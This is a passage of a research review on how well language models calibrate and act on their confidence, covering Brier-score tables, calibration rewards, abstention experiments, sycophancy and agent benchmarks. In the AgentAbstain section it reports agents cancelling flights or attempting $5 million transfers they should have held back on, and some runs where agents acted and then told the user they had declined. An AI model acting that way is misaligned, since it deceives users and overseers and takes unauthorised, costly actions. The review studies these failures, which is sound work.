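| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.069 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.086 | 0.143 |
| Human tester | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.053 | 0.208 |
| GPT-5 Standard | 76.6% | 0.117 | 0.067 | 0.179 |
| GPT-5 High | 75.8% | 0.121 | 0.076 | 0.183 |
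| GPT-5 Mini | 72.1% | 0.131 | 0.091 | 0.201 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 70.5% | 0.133 | 0.083 | 0.208 |
| GPT-5 Low | 74.9% | 0.141 | 0.078 | 0.188 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.0% | 0.145 | 0.096 | 0.214 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.5% | 0.149 | 0.141 | 0.190 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.8% | 0.183 | 0.110 | 0.207 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.191 | 0.124 | 0.220 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.213 | 0.198 | 0.212 |
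| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.6% | 0.227 | 0.188 | 0.239 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.251 | 0.169 | 0.244 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.344 | 0.247 |

The guessing baseline is a misleading comparison for the five models that scored worse than it. It is the score of someone who is right a quarter of the time and always states 25% confidence. The model in the earlier example that always said 60% was perfectly calibrated, but its score of 0.24 is also worse than the baseline. The last column instead shows the score for always stating the same probability. Compared with that, 12 of the 15 models did better, Gemini 2.5 Pro did about the same, Claude Sonnet 4 did slightly worse, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did much worse. Nearly all of Flash-Lite's stated probabilities were either close to 25% or between 80% and 100%, whereas Claude Opus 4.6 used the whole range.

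The two leaders also differ in the same column. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 0.103 largely by getting more questions right, and improved on its constant by only 0.040. Claude Opus 4.6 improved on its constant by 0.079, and the human tester by 0.103. The tester was less accurate than either model but seems to have been the best at knowing which of her answers to trust. However, one person is weak evidence about people in general, and someone who finds the right web page within a minute knows that she has the answer. The tester's published scores in the four categories also average 66%, which doesn't fit the overall figure of 70.5%.

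On the unknowable questions, the better models tended to give 25% confidence although they were right considerably more often than that. ffrench-Constant and colleagues call this underconfidence and prefer it to overconfidence. It may show little about self-knowledge, because the prompt specified 25 for a guess and the models only had to recognise the type of question. The whole benchmark has a similar weakness. Nearly all the models found the mathematics easy, so a model could achieve much of its resolution by giving 95% for every calculation and 25% for every unknowable question, without judging any single answer. The published measures do not include AUROC, either within categories or overall.

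Larger models had better Brier scores than smaller ones of the same generation, and GPT-5 did better with standard or high reasoning effort than with low. The test had only 200 questions, all multiple choice and in English, so gaps of 0.01 or 0.02 between models could easily come from the choice of questions. These models are all older than GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, which Potash tested for coherence.

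### Before and after post-training

Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic reported in 2022 that large language models were well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions when the questions were suitably formatted. Their models could also estimate whether they would know the answer to a question, but these estimates were less well calibrated on new kinds of task.

A year later, OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 showed that before reinforcement learning, the probabilities the model gave to the options A, B, C and D closely matched how often each was right. After this post-training, they matched much less well.

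*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) attributes the good calibration at the start to text-prediction training. This training penalises a model by −log of the probability it gave to the text that came next, which is also a proper scoring rule. If a model gives one continuation 80% in contexts where it occurs only 60% of the time, and a single alternative takes up the rest, its average loss is 0.78. Giving 60% would cut the loss to 0.67, so training tends to remove the error. Reinforcement learning replaces this penalty with a reward for something else, such as high ratings, which removes the pressure towards calibration.

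The GPT-4 result, however, concerns token probabilities, whereas users read the confidence a model states in words. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) reports that either measure can be well calibrated when the other is not, and that a post-trained model's stated confidence is sometimes better calibrated than its token probabilities. The paper also cites an effect of the chat format, in which post-trained models are more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer presented as the user's. The results for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5 show that a post-trained model's stated confidence can be fairly well calibrated, at least on multiple-choice questions, so post-training does not always destroy calibration.

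Developers seldom publish calibration results for their own models. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense looked at technical reports and model cards for nine model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2. Each family's documents gave results on dozens of benchmarks, but none reported calibration. The researchers offer this as an illustration and admit that they may have missed isolated cases. The omission is odd because measuring calibration takes little extra work. Most benchmarks already record whether each answer is right, so a developer would only have to collect a confidence score with it.

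### Why accuracy-only grading rewards guessing

Kalai and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong. The researchers trace errors like this to two causes.

One source of error is the text-prediction stage. A model can't work out a person's birthday from their name, so the date has to appear in its training text, preferably more than once. "Why Language Models Hallucinate" proves that, in an idealised setting, the error rate on such arbitrary facts is at least roughly the share of them that appear exactly once. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the training text contains no errors.

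A model's token probabilities can be well calibrated even when the text it produces is overconfident. For example, a model with no information about a person's birthday might give each date a probability of 1/365, which is perfectly calibrated. But the software picks one date, and the user sees it stated without any doubt, although such an answer is wrong 364 times out of 365.

Post-training could teach the model to write "I don't know" instead. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests are the other cause, because they discourage this. A typical benchmark gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or an abstention. A guess with a 1% chance of being right then has an expected score of 0.01, while abstaining scores zero. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine graded answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for abstaining. Developers choose data, methods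 and models partly by such scores, so they tend to select for guessing.

Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold t in the question and to subtract t/(1 − t) points for each error. A model that is right with probability p then expects

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

points for answering, which is above zero only if p is greater than t. At t = 0.75 the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points, and the expected score is 4p − 3. A model that is 80% likely to be right gains 0.2 points on average by answering, one that is 70% likely loses 0.2, and one at exactly 75% breaks even. (The 2025 paper prints a penalty of 2 for this threshold, but its own formula gives 3.) Giving three quarters of a point for abstaining and nothing for an error creates the same incentive.

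The Nature version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), adds evidence that the incentive affects how models rank. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost everything and got more than three quarters of the questions wrong. It still had slightly higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, which abstained often and made far fewer errors. When the prompt stated how the grader would treat errors, GPT-5-mini became the more accurate of the two. Kalai and colleagues also tried a simple precaution on four models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Each model answered twice and abstained if it judged the two answers inconsistent. All four made fewer errors but also lost accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the precaution.

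When grading counts only correct answers, guessing never lowers a model's score. The proof is simple and hard to dispute, but it doesn't show how much of any particular model's overconfidence comes from such grading.

### Rewarding accurate confidence

*Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) points out that a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one is the same whatever confidence the model states, so it doesn't penalize a confident error more than a hesitant one. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained the model Qwen3-8B on mathematics with this reward. Its accuracy on mathematics benchmarks rose from 59% to 64%, but its expected calibration error (ECE) barely changed, falling from 0.34 to 0.32. On other subjects, its ECE rose from 0.47 to 0.52. The model was already overconfident before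 this training, and the reward did almost nothing to correct that.

Mehul Damani and colleagues proposed adding a Brier penalty to the reward, a method known as RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards):

R = y − (c − y)²

A right answer given with 90% confidence scores 0.99, and a wrong one scores −0.81. If the answer has probability p of being right and the model states confidence c, the expected reward is p² − (c − p)². The model does best by stating c = p, which leaves p², so it also gains by picking the answer most likely to be right.

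In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026), Guo, Gu and colleagues used a reward that is algebraically the same. On factual questions, their model's ECE fell from 0.383 to 0.049 and its Brier score from 0.504 to 0.166, while accuracy rose slightly, from 34.5% to 35.8%. The model could have achieved most of the Brier improvement by stating 36% confidence in every answer, which would have scored about 0.23. Lowering the score further to 0.166 required it to tell some of its right answers from its wrong ones.

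*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) describes training a small agent to state its chance of success as it worked through simulated household tasks. Its average confidence fell from 0.475 to between 0.08 and 0.16, depending on the reward, against a success rate of 0.057. Much of the gain in calibration came from the agent learning that it usually fails. But AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates successes from failures, also rose in the early steps, by 0.05 to 0.10, compared with 0.02 for a control that rewarded only the format. Among the tenth of early steps with the highest confidence, the success rate rose from 49% to between 56% and 66%.

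In September 2026, critics questioned how much such rewards can achieve. Wang and colleagues sampled answers from three models before any confidence training and found that fewer than 5% of stated confidences were below 50%, even though many of the answers were wrong. Reinforcement learning can only reward what a model produces. Suppose a model is right 40% of the time on one type of question but gives its confidence as "95%" in 99 cases out of 100 and "40%" in the other. The push that training gives to "40%" is proportional to how often the model gives that number, and is about 25 times weaker than if the model gave each number half the time. The model may therefore switch among a few high numbers until its average confidence is about right. After RLCR training, Qwen3-8B's accuracy was 39% lower on a hard mathematics benchmark than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 10%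 lower.

Wang and colleagues conclude from the course of one RLCR run that calibration improved but discrimination did not. Their final results look better, with average AUROC on the mathematics benchmarks rising from 0.72 before any training to 0.82 after RLCR. Transfer to other subjects is the more serious problem. After training on mathematics, ECE was 0.14 on mathematics and 0.31 on trivia, reading and general reasoning. They reduced these figures to 0.09 and 0.18 by first training the model on examples that use every confidence level equally often, which narrowed the gap but did not close it. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* proposes training a numerical readout that gradient methods can adjust directly, instead of training confidence through words.

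### Decision models and changing populations

A decision model outputs its probability directly as a number, but training with the wrong reward can make that number inaccurate too. *SanSi* (2026), which describes a small model that chooses among fixed options, explains why. Suppose the evidence supports option A with a probability of 70%, and the model picks A with probability q. If a right choice earns one point, the expected reward is 0.7q + 0.3(1 − q), which is highest at q = 1. The model therefore learns to give A a probability of 100%. For this reason, *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) predicts that this kind of training causes overconfidence. Subtracting the stated probability from the reward removes the problem, because training then follows the Brier score in expectation. When the right answer is known for every training case, developers can skip reinforcement learning and train directly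 with a proper scoring rule.

Developers can also recalibrate a finished model. They run it on cases that it has not seen, compare its scores with what happened, and fit a correction such as

log-odds(new) = α + β × log-odds(old).

Suppose a hospital finds infections in only 10% of the patients its model scored at 20%. Keeping β at 1 and setting α to −0.81 turns a score of 20% into 10% and a score of 50% into 31%. As long as β is positive, the patients stay in the same order, so AUROC does not change. Recalibration makes the scores match observed infection rates, but it does not make the model better at distinguishing infected patients from uninfected ones.

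The correction is also specific to the population that supplied the data. For example, a model might be perfectly calibrated in a hospital where 10% of patients have the infection, then be moved to one where only 2% do. If infected patients look the same in both hospitals, and so do healthy ones, Bayes' theorem implies that each patient's true odds of infection in the second hospital are the model's odds multiplied by (2/98) / (10/90), or about 0.18. A score of 20% now corresponds to a true risk of 4.4%. With the 10% alarm threshold from the earlier example, every patient with a score between 10% and 38% would set off an alarm even though their true risk is below the level at which the hospital considers one justified.

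Staff can correct for this shift with a new value of α, once they have enough local cases to estimate it. The problem is harder if the new hospital measures blood values differently or a new strain causes other symptoms, because the ranking of patients may then be wrong as well. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) states more generally that the guarantee from calibration rewards holds only on average, for the distribution that produced the data, and assuming training found the best solution. It recommends checking calibration independently on held-out data.

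Even when the data has not shifted, a model can look well calibrated on average because its errors cancel out. Of the applicants a lender scores at a 10% risk of default, 10% might default overall, but only 5% in one town and 15% in another. The lender would then overcharge applicants in the first town for risk and undercharge those in the second.

### Calibration by imitation

Keeling and Street noted the worry that a model might achieve calibration by imitating a calibrated person. Vandeventer, Imrem and Wild (2026) develop a version of this worry in *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning*. They argue that a model's statement of confidence is more generated text, and that a model can learn from human writing what confidence sounds like but not how often confident people are right. They conclude that calibration has to come from outside, through corrections fitted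 to held-out data. All three are affiliated with a company that has a stake in the approach they recommend, but their argument should still be judged on its merits.

Copying people's phrases would not usually make a model calibrated. An expert is calibrated if she is right 80% of the time when she says "80%". A model that copies her words but knows less, and is right only half the time, is overconfident by 30 points. Imitation therefore explains well why so many models overstate their confidence, but it doesn't explain well why some don't. A Brier-type reward also depends on whether the model's own answers were right, and no human text contains that record.

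In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Cacioli (2026) had a small model, Gemma 3 4B, answer each of 2,000 trivia questions ten times, then trained it to state a confidence based on how many of the ten answers were right. As a control, he trained a second copy on the same material with the confidence figures shuffled at random among the questions. Both copies saw the same numbers in the same format, so they should have done equally well if they were only learning how confident speakers sound. On new questions, the copy trained on the real figures reached an AUROC of 0.774, up from 0.554 before training, while the shuffled copy scored 0.501.

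The result needs replication, because Cacioli's planned experiment failed and the success came from a change he made afterwards. The planned experiment trained the model only on questions where its most common answer was right, which gave it almost no examples of low confidence. The model's stated confidence was also almost always either 5% or 95%. It was right on 22% of the answers given with 5% confidence and 77% of those given with 95%, so its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well but was poorly calibrated. Its accuracy on trivia also fell by 7.5 percentage points.

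This control does not rule out a subtler form of the objection. The model might have learned which kinds of question it tends to get wrong, such as those about obscure people. That would be real knowledge about its own accuracy, but it would not involve monitoring the answer at hand. An outsider with the same record could have it too, just as a teacher can predict which exam questions her pupils will fail.

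Experimenters could separate these possibilities by asking questions that are easy for people and hard for the model. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, it answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials. The model would be sure of such answers if its confidence were copied from people, but not if its confidence tracked its own reliability. Experimenters could also teach a model new facts on one subject, without mentioning confidence, and see whether its confidence rises only on that subject. The test that would be hardest to pass by imitation would compare the model with a second one that had learned from the first model's entire record of successes and failures. If the first model still predicted its own mistakes better, it would have to be using information the second lacked, most likely from its activations.

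## Whether uncertainty changes what a model does

One of the five conditions for doubt is that it affects action. A weather forecaster could be perfectly calibrated, and useful to other people, yet fail this condition by going out without a coat whenever she gave rain a 90% chance. Another condition is revision for reasons, which a model could fail by changing its answer merely because someone objects. Researchers can test for the first by giving a model a way to hold back, and for the second by challenging its answers.

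### An option to abstain

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) reports a four-phase experiment on GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B and models from DeepSeek and Qwen. In Phase 1, each model answered 1,000 factual questions, such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010, with four options and no way to decline. The researchers measured confidence in two ways. First, they took the probability the model gave to its chosen option and rescaled it, using separate questions, to match accuracy. Second, they showed the model its own answer in a separate session and asked it to choose one of ten confidence labels, from "No chance" to "Almost certain".

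Phase 2 used the same questions but added a fifth option, abstaining. The prompt advised caution and warned that some questions might have no correct answer, although all of them had one. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions. Its accuracy on the rest was 69.1%, only slightly higher than the 63.7% it scored when it had to answer everything. If its underlying answers stayed the same, then per 1,000 questions it withheld about 337 right answers to avoid about 229 wrong ones. That is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does at least about one and a half times as much harm as a right answer does good.

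To find out what decided which questions it skipped, Kumaran and colleagues fitted a logistic model:

P(abstain) = σ(β_0 + β_C × confidence + β_D × difficulty), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

Confidence here is the rescaled probability from Phase 1, so the option to abstain could not have influenced it. Difficulty is how often GPT-4o got the question right over 20 runs with the options shuffled. The model is equally likely to answer or abstain when the sum in the brackets is zero, which gives an implicit threshold:

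threshold = −(β_0 + β_D × difficulty) / β_C.

For GPT-4o, the coefficient on confidence (β_C) was −4.87 in the version with confidence alone, so near the threshold, ten more points of confidence cut the chance of abstaining by about 12 points. Kumaran and colleagues put the threshold at roughly 77%. That figure is uncertain, because the coefficients they report for confidence alone give 2.746/4.871, or about 56%.

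To test whether GPT-4o had simply learned that certain kinds of question call for an "I don't know", the researchers added measures of each question's difficulty, topic and wording to the analysis, along with how much relevant text a Wikipedia search returned. The standardised effect of confidence was 0.99, about ten times that of any other measure. Even so, confidence alone predicted individual decisions only modestly, with a pseudo-R² (a measure of fit on which 0 means no improvement over a constant rate) of 0.106.

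### Steering and instructed thresholds

In Phase 3, the researchers tested whether confidence affects abstention or is only correlated with it by steering Gemma 3 27B on 500 new questions. They derived the steering direction by comparing 25 high-confidence trials with 25 low-confidence trials. The model abstained on about 28% of questions without steering, 66.5% with the strongest push towards low confidence, and 7.0% with the strongest push towards high confidence.

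A mediation analysis then estimated how much of the effect came through different routes. About 67% came through a shift of probability between the real options and the option to abstain, and another 26% came through a change in how readily the model abstained at a given level of confidence.

Both results are weaker than they seem. The researchers sorted trials into high and low confidence by subtracting the model's probability of abstaining from its probability of choosing its best real option. Gemma always output its most probable option, so it abstained exactly when this gap was negative. An intervention that increases the gap should therefore reduce abstention almost by definition, and the mediation analysis treated the change in the same gap as the main route by which the intervention affected abstention. The experiment shows that researchers can control the decision from inside the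 network, but it doesn't clearly show that they did so by changing the model's confidence in an answer rather than its tendency to choose the abstain option.

Phase 4 left the activations alone and changed the instructions. The prompt told the model to estimate silently how likely it was to be right and to answer only if that figure exceeded a threshold T, which ran from 0% to 100% in steps of ten. GPT-4o abstained more as T rose, and its Phase 1 confidence mattered about as much as the instruction, with standardised effects of 1.09 and 1.03. Ignoring difficulty, which made almost no difference, the threshold at which it abstained half the time was

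T_50 = 1.80 × confidence − 97.6, in percentage points.

A model that followed the instruction exactly would, at 80% confidence, start abstaining when the threshold T passed 80%. At that confidence, GPT-4o was already abstaining half the time when T was 46%. It used its confidence, but was far more cautious than the prompt required. DeepSeek's model gave its confidence and the threshold almost equal weight.

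The evidence for these results is limited. Kumaran and colleagues tested a fifth model, Llama 3.1 70B, but dropped it because it abstained only 4% of the time in Phase 2, so their findings cover only models that abstain often enough to study. The Phase 4 prompt had little effect on Gemma until the researchers tried 20 paraphrases and kept the one that produced the most abstention at T = 100%. They steered only one model. None of the models wrote out reasoning before answering, and none was a frontier model in 2026.

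### What stated confidence predicts

The models' stated confidence predicted abstention in all four models, even after the researchers accounted for the probability-based measure. However, it was worse than that measure at separating right answers from wrong ones. A probe on Gemma's activations just before it answered could partly predict both measures, which suggests that each captures only part of a richer internal state.

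*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) followed this up with eight models, four of which wrote out reasoning. Each model answered a question and stated its confidence. It was told only afterwards that it could either send the answer to a user or replace it with "I don't know". For the four models that did not write out reasoning, confidence stated on the ten-label scale predicted this choice better than it predicted correctness, by 0.05 to 0.26 in AUROC. The rescaled probabilities mostly showed no such gap.

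A gap could arise even if stated confidence were only an estimate of being right, since a model might send every answer whose stated confidence was above some level. Kumaran therefore removed the part of stated confidence that overlapped with the rescaled probabilities. The remainder still predicted the choice but barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones. In these models, a stated confidence of 85% seems to reflect readiness to stand by the answer more than an 85% chance of being right.

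The study also provides better causal evidence than the Gemma 3 experiment. Kumaran took a direction associated with stated confidence from Gemma 4's activations before any prompt had mentioned abstaining. Adding it still shifted the model's later decision about whether to abstain. So a state inside the network influences both the confidence the model reports and whether it abstains. But that state is only loosely related to whether the answer is correct, which makes it a poor form of doubt.

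### Thresholds that people set

Decision models hold back in a simpler way, by using a reject option. The hospital's pair of thresholds is one example, because it sends close cases to a doctor. Under C. K. Chow's rule, the model rejects a case when the chance of an error is greater than the loss from rejecting the case divided by the loss from an error. If a review is a tenth as bad as a mistake, the model decides only the cases in which it is at least 90% likely to be right.

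This treats the reviewer as if she never made mistakes. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) sets out an alternative, learning to defer, which takes her error rate into account. Training minimises the average of

(1 − r) × L(model) + r × (L(expert) + c),

where r is 1 if the system defers and 0 if it decides, L is the loss from each one's mistakes, and c is the cost of asking. Suppose asking costs as much as a 5% chance of error. For one patient, the model has a 30% chance of being wrong and the doctor 28%, so the system should decide for itself, since 30 is less than 33. For another, the model's chance is only 15% but the doctor's is 2%, so the system should defer. It hands over the case about which the model is less uncertain.

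In both schemes, people set the penalties, the software applies them, and the model only supplies a score. *ReDAct* (2026) extends this arrangement to agents: a small language model proposes each action with an uncertainty score, and the surrounding program can pass the step to a larger, more expensive model. Uncertainty changes what such a system does, but only through the surrounding program. By contrast, nobody chose GPT-4o's threshold in Phase 2. A sceptic could reply that training set it and that the prompt's advice to be careful probably moved it, but training and advice also shape a doctor's caution.

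### Clinging to an answer and giving way

A doubter should not only hold back but also revise its answer by the right amount. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked models which of two figures was a city's latitude, then gave them advice from a fictional second model. The prompt included the adviser's answer and its stated accuracy, from 50% to 100%, and either showed or hid the answering model's own first answer. Hiding the first answer gives a clean baseline that is impossible with people, because they remember what they said.

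Gemma 3 12B changed its answer 32.5% of the time when its first answer was hidden and 13.1% of the time when it was visible. Seeing its own answer again gave the model no evidence that the answer was right, but with the answer visible and no advice, it never changed its answer and was 21 points more confident than the evidence warranted.

To test whether Gemma was just copying the text in front of it, the researchers gave it an easy task, picking the even number out of two, and falsely presented the wrong number as its own answer. Gemma switched 74.5% of the time, so it was still taking the question into account. In another version, they told Gemma that the visible answer came from a different model, and the effect of seeing the answer disappeared. Gemma changed the answer in 33.2% of cases when it was visible and 31.3% when it was hidden. The bias seems to be towards the model's own answers,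 much as people tend to defend choices they have already made.

Opposing advice had the reverse effect. Suppose a model is 80% confident and an adviser who is right 70% of the time disagrees. Bayes' theorem multiplies the odds of 4:1 by 30/70, giving 1.7:1, or 63%, so the model should keep its answer. When its first answer was hidden, Gemma's confidence moved on average 2.58 times as far as the theorem required. In this example, that would lower it to 37% and reverse the answer. When the advice agreed with Gemma's answer, its confidence moved 1.1 times as far as required, which is nearly correct.

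The same pattern appears in the confidence level above which Gemma usually kept its answer. In a two-option question, a Bayesian keeps her answer whenever her confidence is higher than the adviser's accuracy.

| Accuracy of the opposing adviser | Confidence at which a Bayesian stands firm | Confidence at which Gemma usually stood firm |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 77% |
| 60% | 60% | 92% |
| 70% | 70% | 96% |

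Advice that is right half the time is no better than chance, so the top row shows the effect of pressure without evidence. Gemma usually changed its answer under this pressure unless it was more than 77% confident. GPT-4o also tended to keep its earlier answer when it could see it, and gave too much weight to opposing advice. OpenAI's o1-preview also tended to keep answers it could see, but the researchers did not have access to its probabilities, so they could not measure how much it updated.

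*Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2024) describes an earlier experiment in which researchers asked GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo and a Mistral model to reconsider their answers to reasoning puzzles, without giving them any new information. The models tended to keep right answers more than wrong ones, but their second answers were often less accurate overall. The paper concludes that such models have no internally coherent sense of confidence. That goes too far, given that in the later work Gemma's initial confidence strongly predicted whether it would switch answers. Gemma had a usable confidence signal but combined it badly with what it read.

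### Telling revision from compliance

A changed answer does not reveal why it changed. When a user disagrees, her disagreement is itself some evidence, since she may know something. One way to separate the two influences is to write the shift in a model's credence as

change in log-odds = log(likelihood ratio) + s,

where the likelihood ratio measures how much the user's statement should count as evidence, and s is the extra movement towards what she seems to want. Suppose the model is 80% confident in one of two options, and a user who is right 60% of the time prefers the other. The ratio is 1.5, so its confidence should fall to 73%. If it falls to 73% when a neutral source with the same record disagrees, but to 50% when the user does, the difference is compliance. The experimenter has to hold the evidence fixed and vary who benefits from agreement, then hold the speaker fixed and vary the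 evidence.

*BASIL* (2025) tests for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, on this principle. It finds sycophantic shifts across several models even after allowing for rational responses to what the user said. How much harm these shifts do depends on how strongly the model already reacts to information. A model that overreacts moves further from the Bayesian answer when it also defers to the user, while one that underreacts might move closer to it by accident.

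Gemma's behaviour only partly fits sycophancy. A sycophantic model should overreact to agreement as well as to criticism, but Gemma gave agreement roughly its proper weight. Its tendency to stick to visible answers doesn't look like deference either.

*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) found that interventions against sycophancy can make models less responsive to information in the prompt generally. A developer who measured only how often a model gave in to pressure would count that as success, although the model might now ignore a user who had found a real mistake. A better test would also check what the model does after it changes an answer. If a document leads a model to move the date of a battle ten years later, the model should also revise the general's age at the battle, and it should keep the new date if the user objects without giving a reason.

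### Reasoning training and unanswerable questions

All the questions in these experiments had answers, but many real questions can't be answered as the user asks them. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a dog owner who asks how much prednisone to give at 5 mg per kilogram without mentioning the dog's weight. The researchers assembled 20 datasets with over 35,000 unanswerable questions, including ones with false premises, missing details or no known answer, and tested 20 models. A response counted as abstaining if it expressed uncertainty or pointed out the problem, so a model did not have to refuse outright.

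Larger models were hardly better than small ones at abstaining, and training for reasoning made abstention worse. Two reasoning models, s1 and a DeepSeek R1 model built on Llama 70B, abstained 24% less on average than the models they came from. Abstention fell even in mathematics and science, which reasoning training targets. Allowing more reasoning usually made it worse still. The models often invented details missing from the question, and some wrote out their uncertainty but then gave a definite answer.

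Rewards for correct final answers are a plausible cause, because they encourage guessing. The researchers followed one series of models through post-training and found that the stage with automatically checked rewards reduced abstention. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models internally represent whether a problem is solvable but fail to abstain when it isn't. In such cases, training has weakened the link between this information and the model's behavior.

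The format probably explains much of the contrast with GPT-4o's heavy abstention in Phase 2. Kumaran and colleagues listed abstaining as a numbered option and recommended caution, whereas the models in AbstentionBench had to raise the problem unprompted. Kirichenko and colleagues found that a carefully written system prompt increased abstention. The models they tested, such as GPT-4o, o1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, are also well behind those of 2026.

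### Whether caution rises with the cost of error

A doctor who is 85% sure of a diagnosis may prescribe a mild cream at once but would want another test before surgery. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models also require more confidence when errors carry a larger penalty. The prompt deducted λ points for each error, following the remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose. Under this scoring, a model should answer only if its confidence is at least λ / (1 + λ), which is 50% for a penalty of 1, 91% for 10 and 99% for 100.

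The models, which included Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2, hardly changed how often they abstained as the penalty λ rose from 0.1 to 100. Their stated confidence stayed flat too. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, GPT-5-nano stated 51% confidence on average at penalties of 10 or more, but only 19% of its decisions matched the rule that its own confidence implied. Telling the models explicitly to use their confidence when deciding made almost no difference.

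Wang and colleagues then applied the rule themselves, discarding every answer whose stated confidence was too low. All ten models scored higher on the exam as a result. GPT-5-nano rose from −0.688 to −0.004 on a scale adjusted for the size of the penalty. But a program that refused every question would have scored zero, higher than all of them. Applying the rule this way helped mainly by removing answers from overconfident models.

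These results seem to conflict with Phase 4, in which GPT-4o did respond to a changing threshold. The Phase 4 prompt stated the required confidence as a percentage, while Wang and colleagues left the model to work it out from a penalty. Smolin and Wilder's strongest models managed a similar conversion when deciding about patients or players in a game. Models may therefore have trouble applying the calculation to their own answers, or they may have a trained habit of answering whatever the user asks. Giving the same model both kinds of prompt would help to distinguish these explanations.

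### Agents that act, ask or stop

An agent can take wrong actions as well as give bad answers. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 263 pairs of tasks in simulated environments with working tools. In the first task of each pair, the agent should go ahead. The second is identical except for one change that makes going ahead a mistake, such as a missing detail, contradictory records or a broken tool. The agent passes the pair only if it acts in the first task and refuses or asks in the second, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero.

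Gemini 3.1 Pro did best of the 17 models, passing 59.5% of pairs, and Claude Opus 4.7 passed 59.4%. On average, models correctly handled 80.6% of the tasks they should carry out but only 59.1% of those they should not. They were best at noticing that they lacked a necessary tool and worst at stopping when sources conflicted. When the problem emerged only during the task, in 74% of the failures the agent carried on after a tool had returned evidence of the problem.

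The models were also no more careful when a task involved changing something than when it involved producing a report. They correctly held back in 58.5% of tasks that involved a change and 61.8% of tasks that involved a report. This is only a rough test of whether models respond to the stakes, because sending an email and transferring money both count as changes. But seven models cancelled a flight before noticing that the instructions for rebooking contradicted each other, and three tried to transfer $5 million and failed only because the simulated account did not hold enough money.

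In 2.6% of the runs where agents should have held back, they carried out the action and then told the user they had declined. Someone who read only the final message would believe the agent had been cautious. Liu and colleagues caught these cases by checking the record of tool calls as well as the text.

Agents can also ask too much. Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Ask, Relax, or Act?*, distinguish being unsure what the user wants from being unsure what to do. Suppose an assistant is helping a user find a flat and doesn't know whether she cares more about price or distance. If one flat is both the cheapest and the nearest, the assistant should pick it without asking, because her answer could not change the choice. If the cheapest flat is far away, it should ask, and if no flat meets her conditions, it should propose the smallest change to them. Models could often recognise when they needed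 to ask or propose a change, but they also did so when they already had enough information to justify an action. Even when they were right to ask, they didn't always ask a question whose answer would help.

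## Whether a model can detect and report its own uncertainty

An agent may stop and ask a question only because its training favoured caution in that kind of task. It would then not meet the second of the five conditions for doubt, which is registering that its own judgement might be wrong. To meet that condition, a model needs an internal state that tracks how reliable its answer is. To report its doubt accurately, it must also use that state when it gives its confidence.

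### A signal of accuracy and a signal of confidence

Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, looked for both in small models from three families, Llama, Qwen and Mistral, with 7 to 8 billion parameters each. One prompt asked only for an answer. Another asked only for a confidence rating from 0 to 100 and told the model not to solve the problem. They ran each question 50 times to measure the model's actual success rate on it.

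The researchers then fitted probes to the model's activations at the end of the prompt, before it had written anything. In Qwen2.5-7B, the first probe's output had a correlation of 0.80 with the success rate. On new questions, this probe explained up to 55% of the variation in success, and a second probe explained up to 85% of the variation in stated confidence.

Each probe is a list of weights, so it marks a direction in activation space. The cosine between two directions u and v,

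cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|),

is 1 if they coincide, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposed. Between the accuracy probe and the confidence probe it stayed below 0.04 in every layer. The part of the network's state that predicted how sure the model would claim to be was almost unrelated to the part that predicted whether it would be right.

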